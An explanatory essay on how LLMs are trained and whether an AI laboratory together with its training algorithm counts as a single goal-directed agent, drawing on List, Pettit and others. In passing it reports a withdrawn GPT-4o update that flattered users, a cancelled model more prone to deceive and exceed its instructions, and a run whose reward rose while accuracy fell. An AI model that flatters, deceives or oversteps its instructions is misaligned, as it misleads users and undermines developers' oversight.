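# AI developers and their training runs as one goal-directed system

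## What do people choose when a model is trained, and what does the algorithm do?

Two linked processes produce an AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT. A training algorithm automatically adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, in very small steps, so that the model's output scores better on some measure. People pick the measure, gather the data, choose the settings, compare the results, discard many of them and decide what to release. The automatic process is the *inner loop*, and the repeated human choices around it are the *outer loop*.

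Both loops seem to be directed at a goal, which raises the question of what is pursuing it. It might be the company, the algorithm, the finished model, the company and its algorithm together, or only the individual people who work at the company. The question is partly philosophical, since people have long argued over whether organisations can have goals of their own. It is also an engineering question, because the answer depends on who or what determines each detail of a model.

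### From raw text to a released chatbot

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are numerical weights, to reduce prediction error (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes nearly everything about how it trains its models, so its Olmo 3 family is a convenient example.

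Training begins with *pretraining*. Developers cut a huge collection of text into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The *loss* is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually follows. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main pretraining stage for its model with 32 billion weights used 5.5 trillion tokens. This stage took about nine and a half days on 512 specialised processors and another 35 days on 1,024. Two much shorter stages followed, one rich in mathematics, code and question answering, the other in long documents.

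The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's *RLHF Book* compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, some dated news items and what looks like leftover text from a web page. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute built on the same base model, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

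*Post-training* makes that difference. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the prediction loss but replaces the web text with example answers that people or existing models wrote. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes answers to a prompt, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. When a task has a checkable result, as in mathematics, a short program can score the answers.

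These later stages can change a model a great deal with little computation. Türkoğlu cites OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, in which human raters preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the project's largest models, reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Developers have since used far more computation for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used it to raise its R1-Zero model's score on a competition mathematics test from 15.6% to 77.9%, without first fine-tuning the model on examples.

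The developer then tests the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, describes how the company tested candidate ChatGPT models at the time. It ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and safety tests that could block a launch. Experienced staff talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks", and a small number of users tried it. The company then decided whether to launch.

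### One step of the inner loop

Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all rest on the same operation, which the algorithm repeats a very large number of times:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

or, in symbols, w′ = w − η∇L(w).

Here w is the list of the model's weights before the step, w′ is the list after it, and L is the loss. The gradient, ∇L(w), has one entry for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. The step size η (eta), usually called the learning rate, scales how far the weights move. The minus sign means they move in the direction that lowers the loss.

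Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its loss is (w − 3)², so the best weight is 3. If the weight is now 5, the loss is 4 and the gradient, 2(w − 3), is also 4. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6, and the loss falls to 2.56. With a step size of 1.5, the new weight is −1, and the loss rises to 16. The algorithm applies the same rule in both cases, but the result depends on the step size, which somebody has to pick.

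Real training differs mainly in scale, though common optimisers also rescale each weight's step according to its recent gradients. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, the step size rose to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 steps, then fell to about a tenth of that. Each step used a batch of about 8 million tokens, so 5.5 trillion tokens require nearly 700,000 steps.

In reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts the model to increase its reward, which is equivalent to using the negative of the reward as the loss. GRPO, a popular method, has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the model writes eight answers, a correct one earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two are correct. The average is 0.25. The correct answers score 0.75 above the average and become more likely, while the wrong ones score 0.25 below it and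 become less likely. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the answers provide no training signal. In *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to failed reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) recommends giving partial credit when the reward stays at zero like this. That change is part of the outer loop, since a person changes the reward and the algorithm stays the same.

A *run* is one complete execution of the inner loop under fixed settings. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during a run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models calls these copies "snapshots".

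### What the update rule leaves open

The formula takes a loss, data, a step size and starting weights as inputs. It doesn't determine any of these, when to stop, or what to do with the result.

The most obvious choice people make is the objective. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains one such choice. A program could unambiguously check the response to every prompt in the training set, so the developers scored responses with programs and avoided a learned reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". Programs can rarely check a chatbot's responses this clearly. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, and the relative weighting of these signals shapes the model's behaviour.

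A made-up case shows how much the weighting can matter. Answer A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval; answer B scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the reward, A wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If the two count equally, B wins by 0.75 to 0.65, and the same algorithm pushes the model toward B instead. Even a carefully weighted reward is, in the words of the *RLHF Book*, "at best a proxy objective" for what people want.

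Developers have at least as much choice over data. They decide which sources to include, how often to repeat them and in what order to use them. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the developers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, evaluated several data orderings for a late stage of training and built the final one-billion-weight model from the third.

*Hyperparameters* are settings, such as the learning rate (step size), that people choose and the inner loop does not adjust. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training is less developed, so they have to run multiple experiments to find good values. For fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 processors for 36 hours, then spent about half a day evaluating and merging the results.

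Even the *random seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of pseudo-random choices in a run, affects the result. *TACT* (2026), a project on English tutoring, uses seed 42 for the starting values of newly added weights, the shuffling of data and other random operations during training. Nobody has a reason in advance to prefer 42 to 43, but *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that fine-tuning results vary noticeably with the seed, and its developers kept the best single run for each model size.

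Developers also decide when to stop training. The learning-rate schedule for the larger Olmo 3 model covered 5.93 trillion tokens, but the developers stopped at 5.5 trillion. After releasing the first version, they continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

After a run finishes, developers choose which of its many checkpoints to keep, and they don't always choose the last. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a team that chose the checkpoint from step 1,056,000, although it had later ones up to step 1,067,920. The team also tried *merging*, which means averaging the weights of several checkpoints, but its best equal-weight average scored 77.28 on English accuracy, against 77.39 for the checkpoint it kept. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's developers compared merges over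 windows of three different lengths and chose a merge as the final base model. In some experiments, such as *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), an AI model makes these kinds of choices.

People choose among runs and checkpoints using *held-out evaluations*, tests whose results do not feed into the inner loop. These results can diverge from the training measure. In one of the runs Verma described, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and an algorithm that works only from the reward cannot detect that fall. Ettinger and colleagues use "held-out" in a stricter sense, for a set of tests that they did not run on their base models before release, so that the scores could not influence their own decisions.

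Outsiders see little of this selection. Verma calls the field's published record "the small fraction of runs that worked", so it is hard to say how many candidates developers considered before releasing a typical model.

The last choice is whether to release a model, and in what form. OpenAI scrapped the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Anthropic released one set of weights in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to vetted partners.

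Many of these choices affect a model's *dispositions*, its stable tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances, such as flattering users who show it their poems. A developer who leaves a setting at its default still influences these dispositions. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith write that once the company decides to create Claude, "even inaction is a kind of action". They also acknowledge a commercial incentive that might affect which traits the company brings out.

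### What might be pursuing a goal

Whether any of this counts as pursuing a goal depends on what an agent is. The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets a deliberately low bar. An agent is an entity, within some environment, that meets at least three conditions:

- It has states that represent how things are, as beliefs do.
- It has states that set how it would like things to be, as desires or goals do.
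- It has a capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. It takes both the belief and the desire to explain the walk. The conditions don't require emotions or a conscience, and List treats moral agency as a further, more demanding matter. He thinks animals, robots and firms can all meet the conditions, though he allows that some of the weaker AI systems are better seen as advanced tools.

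The conditions give five candidate answers when applied to making a model. One, called the *composite* here, is the laboratory's people and procedures together with the training algorithm they operate.

| Candidate | What would represent the world | What would set the goal | What would count as acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The laboratory | Test results, reports, the shared judgement of staff | Plans, budgets, written descriptions of the model it wants | Starting and stopping runs, releasing models |
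| The algorithm | The current weights and the gradient | The loss or the reward | Changing the weights |
| The trained model | Information in its weights and in the text before it | Whatever tendencies steer its output | Writing text, using tools |
| The composite | Test results and gradients together | Whatever outcome best explains the choices and the updates | Making and releasing models through both loops |
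| None of these | The beliefs of individual people | The wishes of individual people | What those people do, with software as their tool |

If the laboratory is the agent, the algorithm is part of its equipment. If the algorithm is the agent, people are part of its environment. The trained model could also be considered the agent, but it is the product of the process and hardly exists in finished form for much of its training. On the composite view, the people and the algorithm together form one agent, so a gradient step and a decision to discard a run are parts of the same activity. The system's *aim* is then the outcome that best explains its choices, including those it makes when considerations conflict.

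Several of these answers could be true at once. A laboratory and the model it sells might both meet List's conditions, as could a firm and its employees. Only the last answer rules out the others. On that view, "the lab wants a more honest model" is shorthand for what certain managers and engineers want, just as "Microsoft intends to increase profits" might be shorthand for the intentions of its managers, board members or shareholders. List gives the Microsoft example to dispute that reading.

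## When does an organisation count as an agent in its own right?

People often say that a company wants or believes something, and List thinks such statements can be literally true. As a realist about group agents, he holds that some organised collectives have goals and beliefs over and above those of their members, and act on them. His examples include firms, courts, universities, churches and states. Individualists treat talk of a firm's goals as shorthand for its members' goals.

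Both sides accept that a firm does nothing unless people do something. They disagree about whether describing those people one by one leaves anything out.

### The argument from explanation

List's main argument starts from what social scientists need in order to explain behaviour:

1. We cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave without treating them as agents.
2. If we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for believing that it really has that property.
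3. So we have a provisional justification for believing that these collectives really are agents.

To support the claim about collectives, List points out that economists model a firm as a rational actor with a goal, and that scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. He adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does.

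An individualist can reply that these models are only convenient. An economist who treats a firm as a single profit-maximiser leaves out the managers, but a fuller model can include them, along with their bonuses and rivalries. If the fuller model explains everything the simple one did, there was no need to ascribe a goal to the firm.

Whether an organisation counts as an agent in its own right depends on the question being asked. If someone asks why a laboratory delayed a model in March, a record of who argued what in which meeting might be a complete answer. That record is much less useful for predicting whether the laboratory would delay its next model for the same reason after the head of safety has left and half the board has changed. It would be more useful to know what the laboratory is trying to avoid and how it makes decisions. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) makes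 it a mark of group agents that they have a settled basis for updating their attitudes, which survives changes of personnel. Individualists are right that this basis exists only because people accept it, but the prediction doesn't depend on which people they are.

List compares this way of identifying agents with a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The test involves taking the "intentional stance" towards a thing, which means treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and seeing whether that helps to predict what it does. Dennett calls anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" an intentional system. A volcano fails the test because physical causes explain its behaviour better.

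The step from explanation to reality rests on the broader principle that we find out what exists by looking at what our best scientific theories cannot do without. Physicists need gravity and electromagnetic fields to explain certain phenomena, which gives us reason to think both are real. This justification is provisional because a better theory might not need them.

Useful descriptions don't always refer to real things. A planner may find it useful to know that the average household has 2.4 members, though no such household exists. We can restate this claim without the average household by saying that there are 2.4 times as many people as homes. Individualists want to do the same for firms. If they can restate every claim about a firm's goals in terms of individuals without losing explanatory power, then List's principle gives us no reason to believe in group agents.

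Some philosophers raise the more basic objection that a system isn't necessarily an agent just because beliefs and goals successfully explain its behaviour. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium where philosophers and AI researchers disagreed about this. Dominic Martin proposed three conditions for agency that are close to List's. Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models can behave like agents without having beliefs or desires. Xabier Barandiaran required that an agent actively maintain itself and that some outcomes matter to it.

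The speakers were mainly discussing AI systems, but their conditions can also apply to firms. A company maintains itself in some sense, since it raises money and replaces staff who leave. It is much less clear that anything matters to the company itself, as opposed to the people in it. Someone who accepts Barandiaran's conditions could therefore accept List's account of how firms behave and still deny that firms are agents. List's argument supports calling firms agents only in his own undemanding sense.

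### Three reviewers and one release decision

In some ordinary cases, "the laboratory thinks the model is safe" does not mean "most of the decision-makers think the model is safe", which is the simplest individualist translation.

Suppose three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, must decide whether to release a model. They all accept that the laboratory should release it if and only if it is safe and useful.

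| Reviewer | Is it safe? | Is it useful? | Release it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

A review panel's majority views can be inconsistent even when each reviewer's views are consistent. Suppose the reviewers all agree that a model should be released if and only if it is safe and useful. Most may think the model is safe and most may think it is useful, yet most may oppose releasing it. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes this *discursive dilemma* as a generalised version of a paradox from legal theory.

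The outcome depends on the voting procedure, even when the reviewers' views stay the same. If the panel votes on safety and usefulness and then applies the release rule, the laboratory releases the model, although two of the three reviewers oppose release. If the panel votes only on release, the laboratory withholds the model. It then cannot explain its decision by citing a defect that most reviewers see, because most judge the model safe and most judge it useful.

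The conflict need not be rare. If each reviewer answered each question by tossing a fair coin, there would be 64 equally likely sets of answers, and 6 of them, or about 9%, would produce the conflict. The figure approaches 25% for very large panels. Safety and usefulness would each win a majority half the time, so both would win a quarter of the time, but only about a quarter of the reviewers would think the model was both safe and useful. Real reviewers don't answer at random, and a panel that mostly agrees will run into the problem less often.

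A cleverer voting rule doesn't solve the problem. Pettit cites a theorem that he and List published in 2002. It shows that when the questions are connected as they are here, no rule that meets three conditions can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers for the group. The rule must handle any combination of consistent individual opinions, give every member equal weight, and settle each question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question.

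So a group that wants consistency can't settle each question in isolation. Pettit's simplest remedy is a straw vote, in which the members vote on one question at a time and check each result against the earlier ones. If the results conflict, they discuss which to give up. Ana, Ben and Chloe would accept the votes on safety and usefulness, notice that the vote against release contradicts them, and reconsider. They could choose any of four consistent positions, three of which are against release. Whichever they choose, the panel will hold at least one view that most of its members rejected in the straw vote.

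Pettit's 2003 essay extends the point to any group that avows purposes. A laboratory's three directors might adopt a rule in January, by two votes to one, that any model with dangerous biological skills needs extra safeguards. If they find in June, again by two to one, that a new model has those skills, most of them may still oppose the safeguards, because one director never accepted the rule and another doubts the finding. The laboratory must then abandon the rule, reverse the finding or build safeguards that most directors don't want. Pettit thinks that groups with purposes have to reason as a group in this way, and that doing so makes them intentional subjects.

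Ludwig's *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form* defends the individualist view that a sentence about a group's action describes several people as agents, with no further agent above them. Johannes Himmelreich had offered the discursive dilemma as a counterexample, and Ludwig replies that it works only against a simplified version of his analysis. An individualist can take "the panel approved the model" to mean that the members accept a rule under which certain votes count as approval and that they cast those votes, rather than that most members wanted to release it. On this reading, Chloe helped to approve the model by voting that it was useful, even though she didn't want it released.

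This reply works against anyone who takes the dilemma as proof of an extra entity, because the example contains only people, their votes and a rule. But the individualist translation must include the panel's procedure and, in the directors' case, its past decisions. Someone who knew what Ana, Ben and Chloe each thought about the model still couldn't say whether the laboratory would release it. That is a good reason to study the laboratory as a unit, whether or not one calls it an agent.

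### Acting together without forming an agent

People can also intentionally act together without forming a group agent. The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of *shared intention* covers many such cases. Roughly, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it together, their plans for doing so fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. Two engineers who work together to find out why a training run failed can share an intention in this sense.

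Pettit gives the example of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a child from the sea. They act together for a common goal, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had been hiking and the child was stuck on a crumbling cliff. We can guess what helpful individuals would do in those cases, but the group had a plan for only one situation and no procedure for making other plans.

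A group agent needs such a procedure, which gives it what Pettit calls *purposive flexibility*, the ability to pursue its goals in different ways as circumstances change. A sunflower that follows the sun isn't flexible enough to count as an agent, but a robot that finds bottles of different shapes and sizes and sets them upright is. AI laboratories seem to meet this standard easily. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over bad test results, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. A laboratory with a written release process can often say in advance what it would do if a test went badly.

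The members must also go along with the group knowingly. Pettit contrasts people with ants and bees, whose fixed dispositions can make a colony behave like a single agent. An employee has to understand, at least roughly, that her work contributes to what the company does. She doesn't have to like it, or even have had a decent alternative to the job. An engineer who thinks a launch is premature but prepares it anyway still counts as a participant.

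A group then needs a way to settle what it thinks and wants, so that its members know what they are going along with. Pettit calls this the group's voice. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, thought that it could be a single spokesperson. Whatever an authorised spokesperson states as the group's intention becomes its intention, because the members have agreed to act on it. Pettit notes that if one person decides everything, the group may be better described as a powerful individual with many helpers than as a group agent. A laboratory whose founder can overrule everybody is therefore a weaker candidate than one whose board and reviewers can stop a release.

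Most organisations have to form a single position from many people's views. The discursive dilemma shows why a majority vote on each question isn't enough, since the results can contradict each other even when every voter's views are consistent. A laboratory therefore needs someone who can notice when its decisions conflict and has the authority to send one back. A release committee can do this, as can a board that reviews the committee's work.

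Finally, a group agent can commit itself. Pettit distinguishes three ways of communicating an intention. Someone who reports an intention but fails to act on it can say that she was wrong about her own mind or that she changed it. If she *avows* the intention, she gives up the first excuse, and if she *pledges* it, she gives up both. A group's authorised statements are always at least avowals, because they create the group's intentions and so cannot misdescribe them.

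Many AI laboratories publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. In Pettit's terms, a framework that the laboratory may rewrite whenever it likes is an avowal, while a promise to keep to certain limits even if the laboratory later regrets them would be a pledge. A laboratory can pledge to run a test, but it can't pledge to keep believing that a model is safe, because that belief should depend on the evidence.

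A laboratory with a functioning board, release process and framework meets all of Pettit's conditions, much as an ordinary company does. Documents describing these arrangements are not enough, because the conditions concern how people in the laboratory behave.

### How an employee's act becomes the company's

Suppose an engineer uploads a model's weights to a public website. If the release committee approved the upload and assigned it to her, the company has released a model, but if she did it on her own initiative, the company has suffered a leak, even though her keystrokes might be identical in both cases.

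Peter French, a philosopher who argued in 1979 that corporations can be moral persons, attributed this kind of difference to a corporation's *internal decision structure*, which has two parts. One is a chart of posts and responsibilities, which shows who may decide what. The other is a set of rules for recognising a decision as the corporation's own, including its procedures and basic policies. On his account, when people act within this structure, their separate acts make up a corporate act, done for corporate reasons. One committee member might vote to release a model because she wants a bonus, and another because he wants to avoid another meeting. If the vote follows the procedure and serves an established policy, the company has still released the model for the reason given in that policy.

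In an AI laboratory, the organisation chart would show the board, the executives, the safety reviewers and the teams that run training. The recognition rules would include the release process and the published framework. French thought such a structure could organise the behaviour of machines as well as people, but a training algorithm could still be either part of the agent or one of its tools.

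A company's official structure often doesn't describe how it makes decisions. For example, a chief executive might agree a launch date with two colleagues over dinner, and a committee might approve it a week later. The structure explains why the release counts as official, but the wishes of those three people explain why it happened. Cases where the procedure conflicted with what powerful people wanted can show whether the structure matters. If a failed safety test regularly stops launches that the executives badly want, the structure is affecting what the company does. If the executives always get their way, their wishes explain the company's behaviour better than its structure does.

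### When disagreement matters

A group can be an agent even if its members disagree. List allows for deep and lasting conflicts about what a group should aim at, and even for power struggles, so long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain its overall behaviour. A laboratory's safety researchers may want to delay a model that its product managers want to ship. If the laboratory has a way to settle the matter, and both sides then act on the result, the laboratory has made a decision, much as individual people often do when they are torn.

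Disagreement counts against a group being an agent when it stops the group from reaching a position it can act on. Pettit says that if members can't resolve an inconsistency because nobody will revise a vote, they fail as a group and may have to dissolve. A laboratory fails in the same way if two bodies give conflicting orders and neither can overrule the other, or if staff ignore official decisions and do what they each think best.

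An organisation can apparently lose much of its unity for a few days and then recover it, as OpenAI did in November 2023. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days he had returned, and most of the board had been replaced. The board had the formal authority to speak for OpenAI, but the staff refused to accept its decision. It is hard to say what OpenAI as a whole wanted that weekend, even though the aims of the board, Altman and the employees are easy to identify. Once the parties had agreed on a new board, it again made sense to talk about the company's plans.

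### A laboratory and a loose open-source project

A loose open-source project contrasts with an organisation that counts as an agent in its own right. A few hundred people might download a freely available model, modify it and post their own versions online. They might use one another's data, fix one another's mistakes and chat in a forum, but nobody can decide on behalf of the whole project, and anyone who dislikes a change can keep a separate version.

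Suppose a user discovers that the most popular version flatters people. In a laboratory, someone would be responsible for responding, and there would be a process for deciding whether to withdraw the model. In the loose project, one contributor might retrain her version, another might argue that flattery is harmless, and most would do nothing. The project as a whole would not have decided anything. The contributors resemble List's villagers, who cooperate to provide a public good while remaining separate agents. Some of them may share intentions in Bratman's sense, but that doesn't make the project an agent.

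Whether the code is public has little bearing on whether a group counts as an agent. The Allen Institute works largely in public, but it can decide as an organisation what to train next. Some open-source projects also have elected maintainers, voting rules and a foundation that owns the name, and these could meet Pettit's conditions. Many other projects are intermediate cases.

A loose project might later become an organised one. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how Pettit's theory can explain this kind of change. Pettit holds that a collection of people becomes a group agent when it undertakes to reason as a group, but it is hard to see how it could undertake anything unless it were already an agent.

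Shared intention lets people adopt a charter jointly without already being a group agent. Twenty contributors can each intend that they all adopt it together, just as the strangers on the beach each intended to help form a chain. If they then follow the charter, even when it produces decisions that many of them dislike, the project will be a much better candidate for an agent than it was on the day they signed.

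## Is the training algorithm part of the agent or its tool?

Most of what a laboratory has besides its staff, such as offices, contracts and computers, has no bearing on what it believes or wants. It is harder to say whether the training algorithm is part of the agent or its tool, because over a long run it makes hundreds of thousands of adjustments to a model and produces weights that nobody on the staff could have written down in advance. If the algorithm is part of the agent, then the laboratory and the algorithm together make the model, rather than the laboratory alone.

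Pettit requires a group's members to go along with it knowingly. An update rule can't do that, so the training algorithm can't be part of a laboratory in the way that an engineer is. It might still be part of the laboratory in the way that memory is part of a person's mind, since memory can't knowingly go along with a group either.

### Do a group's attitudes depend only on its members?

One thing *supervenes* on another if the first can't differ unless the second does. The picture on a screen supervenes on the colours of the pixels, because two screens with exactly the same pixels show the same picture. List and Pettit (2006) argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that a group's capacity to act as an agent supervenes on what its members contribute. They call this dependence "setwise", because the group's answer to one question depends on the members' views across many questions, as it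 did with Ana, Ben and Chloe.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the two philosophers apply the thesis to a group's attitudes and actions in general. If they are right, two laboratories whose staff thought and acted exactly alike could not differ in what they believed, wanted or decided, even if their computers were doing different things. That would be a good reason to call the algorithm a tool. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) cites an older and stronger claim by Velasquez, that a corporation's intentions always originate in its members and the corporation merely carries them out.

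The philosopher Brian Epstein found a counterexample in the board that sets subway fares in Boston. The board can make a decision only after the parliamentarian, an official who is not a member, has gavelled it into session. Suppose every member thinks fares should rise and says so. The board has then decided to raise fares, unless the parliamentarian forgot to open the session, in which case the members have only had a conversation. Their opinions are the same either way, and they may not know whether the board has made a decision.

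Epstein's other example is a company whose shareholders have votes in proportion to their shares. Two groups of shareholders could hold the same opinions and reach opposite decisions because the shares are distributed differently. List and Pettit reply that a difference in how two groups are organised will be reflected in how the members are disposed to behave, for instance in how they count votes. That reply doesn't work well for the transport board, since whether the gavel fell is not a fact about any board member's dispositions. One could save the thesis by counting the parliamentarian as a member, but organisations normally get to choose their members, and this one did not include the parliamentarian.

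The same problem arises in more ordinary cases. An electricity company keeps its customers' accounts in an automated system. How much the company believes a customer owes depends on what that system contains, and perhaps no employee has ever looked at the account. A company may also hire an outside lawyer to handle complaints. The lawyer's reply becomes the company's position, even if the legal argument is too complicated for anyone at the company to follow.

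A training run can also produce a counterexample to the supervenience thesis. Two laboratories could be exact duplicates, down to every employee's opinions and habits, except that their runs use different random seeds. Both have a script that publishes a finished model if it scores at least 80 on a certain test. While the staff are asleep, one model scores 80.3 and the other 79.8, so only one laboratory has released a model, although their members don't differ in any way. A defender of the thesis could deny that the first laboratory has released anything until somebody wakes up and approves it. But the staff adopted the script so that they wouldn't need to approve each release, and the public can already download the model.

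These cases show that things other than a group's members help determine what the group has decided, but not that those things are parts of the group. Similarly, whether a gambler has won her bet can depend on a horse that isn't part of her.

### Interpreting a collective that includes machines

*Interpretationism* is a theory of what makes it true that someone has certain beliefs and desires. The philosopher David Lewis set out a version in 1974, and Robbie Williams has developed it since. It uses an imaginary interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person, including what information reaches him and what he does, but starts with no idea what he thinks. The person's beliefs and desires are the ones the interpreter would ascribe in the best overall explanation of his behaviour. A good explanation is simple and presents him as reasonably rational. If a man hears a forecast of rain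 and picks up an umbrella, the interpreter will probably conclude that he expects rain and wants to stay dry. The umbrella could also be explained by saying that he expects sunshine and wants people to laugh at him, but that explanation will fit the rest of his life badly.

People all take in information through much the same senses and act through much the same muscles, but organisations are put together in very different ways. Someone interpreting an organisation must therefore also work out which states count as its evidence and which events count as its actions. A test score in a database might have a large effect on what a laboratory does as an organisation, even though a database has no beliefs, while an engineer's views on football have no effect. The interpreter chooses the account of the organisation's structure that makes the most sense of its behaviour.

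This procedure allows an organisation's evidence and actions to include more than what people think and do. If a security door at an airport closes automatically when a passenger sets off an alarm, airport security has acted, though no guard did anything and the door has no mind. Defenders of this view call this *hybrid* collective intentionality, meaning that an organisation's beliefs, aims and actions come partly from its people and partly from its equipment.

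On this account, much of a training pipeline would count as part of a laboratory's thinking. Suppose a monitoring program detects a sudden rise in the loss, stops the run and restores an earlier checkpoint. The laboratory has evidence that the run is failing, and it responds sensibly, given that it wants a good model. Detecting the rise serves as perception, and restoring the checkpoint serves as action. A person watching a screen could have done the same job, and it would be odd to say that the laboratory made a decision in her case but not in the program's.

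It is less clear how the interpreter should treat individual gradient updates. They help carry out what the laboratory is doing, but they seem too fine-grained to be things it does for reasons. To treat each update as the laboratory's choice, the interpreter would have to find its reason for lowering one particular weight by a tiny amount, then do the same for billions of others. This would add nothing to the explanation that the laboratory was training a model to write better code. Similarly, when someone waves to a friend, thousands of muscle fibres contract, and nobody looks for her reason for contracting each one.

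A muscle is part of a person and a hammer is a tool, but both help carry out what the person is doing. Interpretationism doesn't settle which of them the training algorithm more closely resembles, because it separates the question of what determines an agent's attitudes from what the agent is made of. Someone who fully accepts the theory can conclude that the parliamentarian is part of the transport board, or that the board's rules determine its membership and outsiders sometimes affect its decisions.

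### Reasons to count the algorithm as a part

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the skull. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes their best-known example, in which Inga and Otto each go to a museum. Inga remembers the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers thought the notebook did for Otto what memory did for Inga. Their *parity principle* states that a process outside the head is part of someone's thinking if it would count as part of her thinking inside the head.

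If we apply the parity principle to a laboratory, the staff take the place of the head. Suppose a department of clerks worked out every update by hand. At one weight per second, a single clerk would take about a thousand years to complete one step for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model. But the clerks would surely be part of the laboratory, so an algorithm that does the same work should be too.

But the clerks would count as members because they are people who understand that they work for the laboratory, not because they do arithmetic. If each clerk had a pocket calculator, the calculators would do most of the arithmetic, and few people would call them parts of an agent. The parity principle fits memory better, since whether something is part of someone's memory does seem to depend on what it does.

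Clark and Chalmers also required the external resource to be reliably available, easy to access and automatically trusted. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a language model fails this test when people use it well, because they check its answers, so the model is "consulted, not extended". A training algorithm partly passes. The staff automatically trust the individual updates in a long run, since nobody reviews each one, but they run held-out evaluations on the finished checkpoint before deciding whether to keep it.

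Later writers on the extended mind dropped the parity requirement, which held that a tool must resemble what the brain does. *Hallucinating with AI* describes actors who could perform an enormous number of roles because props, plot diagrams and positions on stage supported their memories. These aids were useful because they worked differently from the brain's own memory. The later view suits training better than parity does, since a gradient step doesn't resemble anything a committee does.

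*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) builds on this tradition to argue that people and AI systems can together form what it calls functional hybrid collective agents. It gives three criteria:

- *Goal alignment*: the components work towards a unified set of goals.
- *Functional complementarity*: the people and the machines contribute different abilities, and together they do what neither could do alone.
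- *Stable interactivity*: they keep adjusting to each other in a reliable way over time.

A laboratory and its training algorithm easily meet the criterion of complementarity, because each does something the other can't. The algorithm computes gradients for billions of weights, and people decide whether the company should want a chatbot that flatters its users. Whether they meet the criterion of interactivity depends on how the laboratory works. A team that changes its reward after studying each run comes much closer to meeting it than a team that starts one long run and accepts the result.

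Goal alignment is the doubtful one, because the algorithm follows a proxy that can diverge from what the laboratory wants, as it did in Verma's failed run. Employees also pursue proxies, such as sales targets, and remain part of the company when the targets are badly designed. But a salesperson can notice that her target has become absurd and tell somebody. The inner loop can't, so the laboratory has to keep the goals aligned from the outside.

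Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give a mathematical argument for the composite in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Like Dennett, they count a group as an agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. Their first example is an *actor-critic* system, a reinforcement learning system with two components. The critic's goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to choose actions for which the critic predicts high reward. Neither component has the reward itself as its goal.

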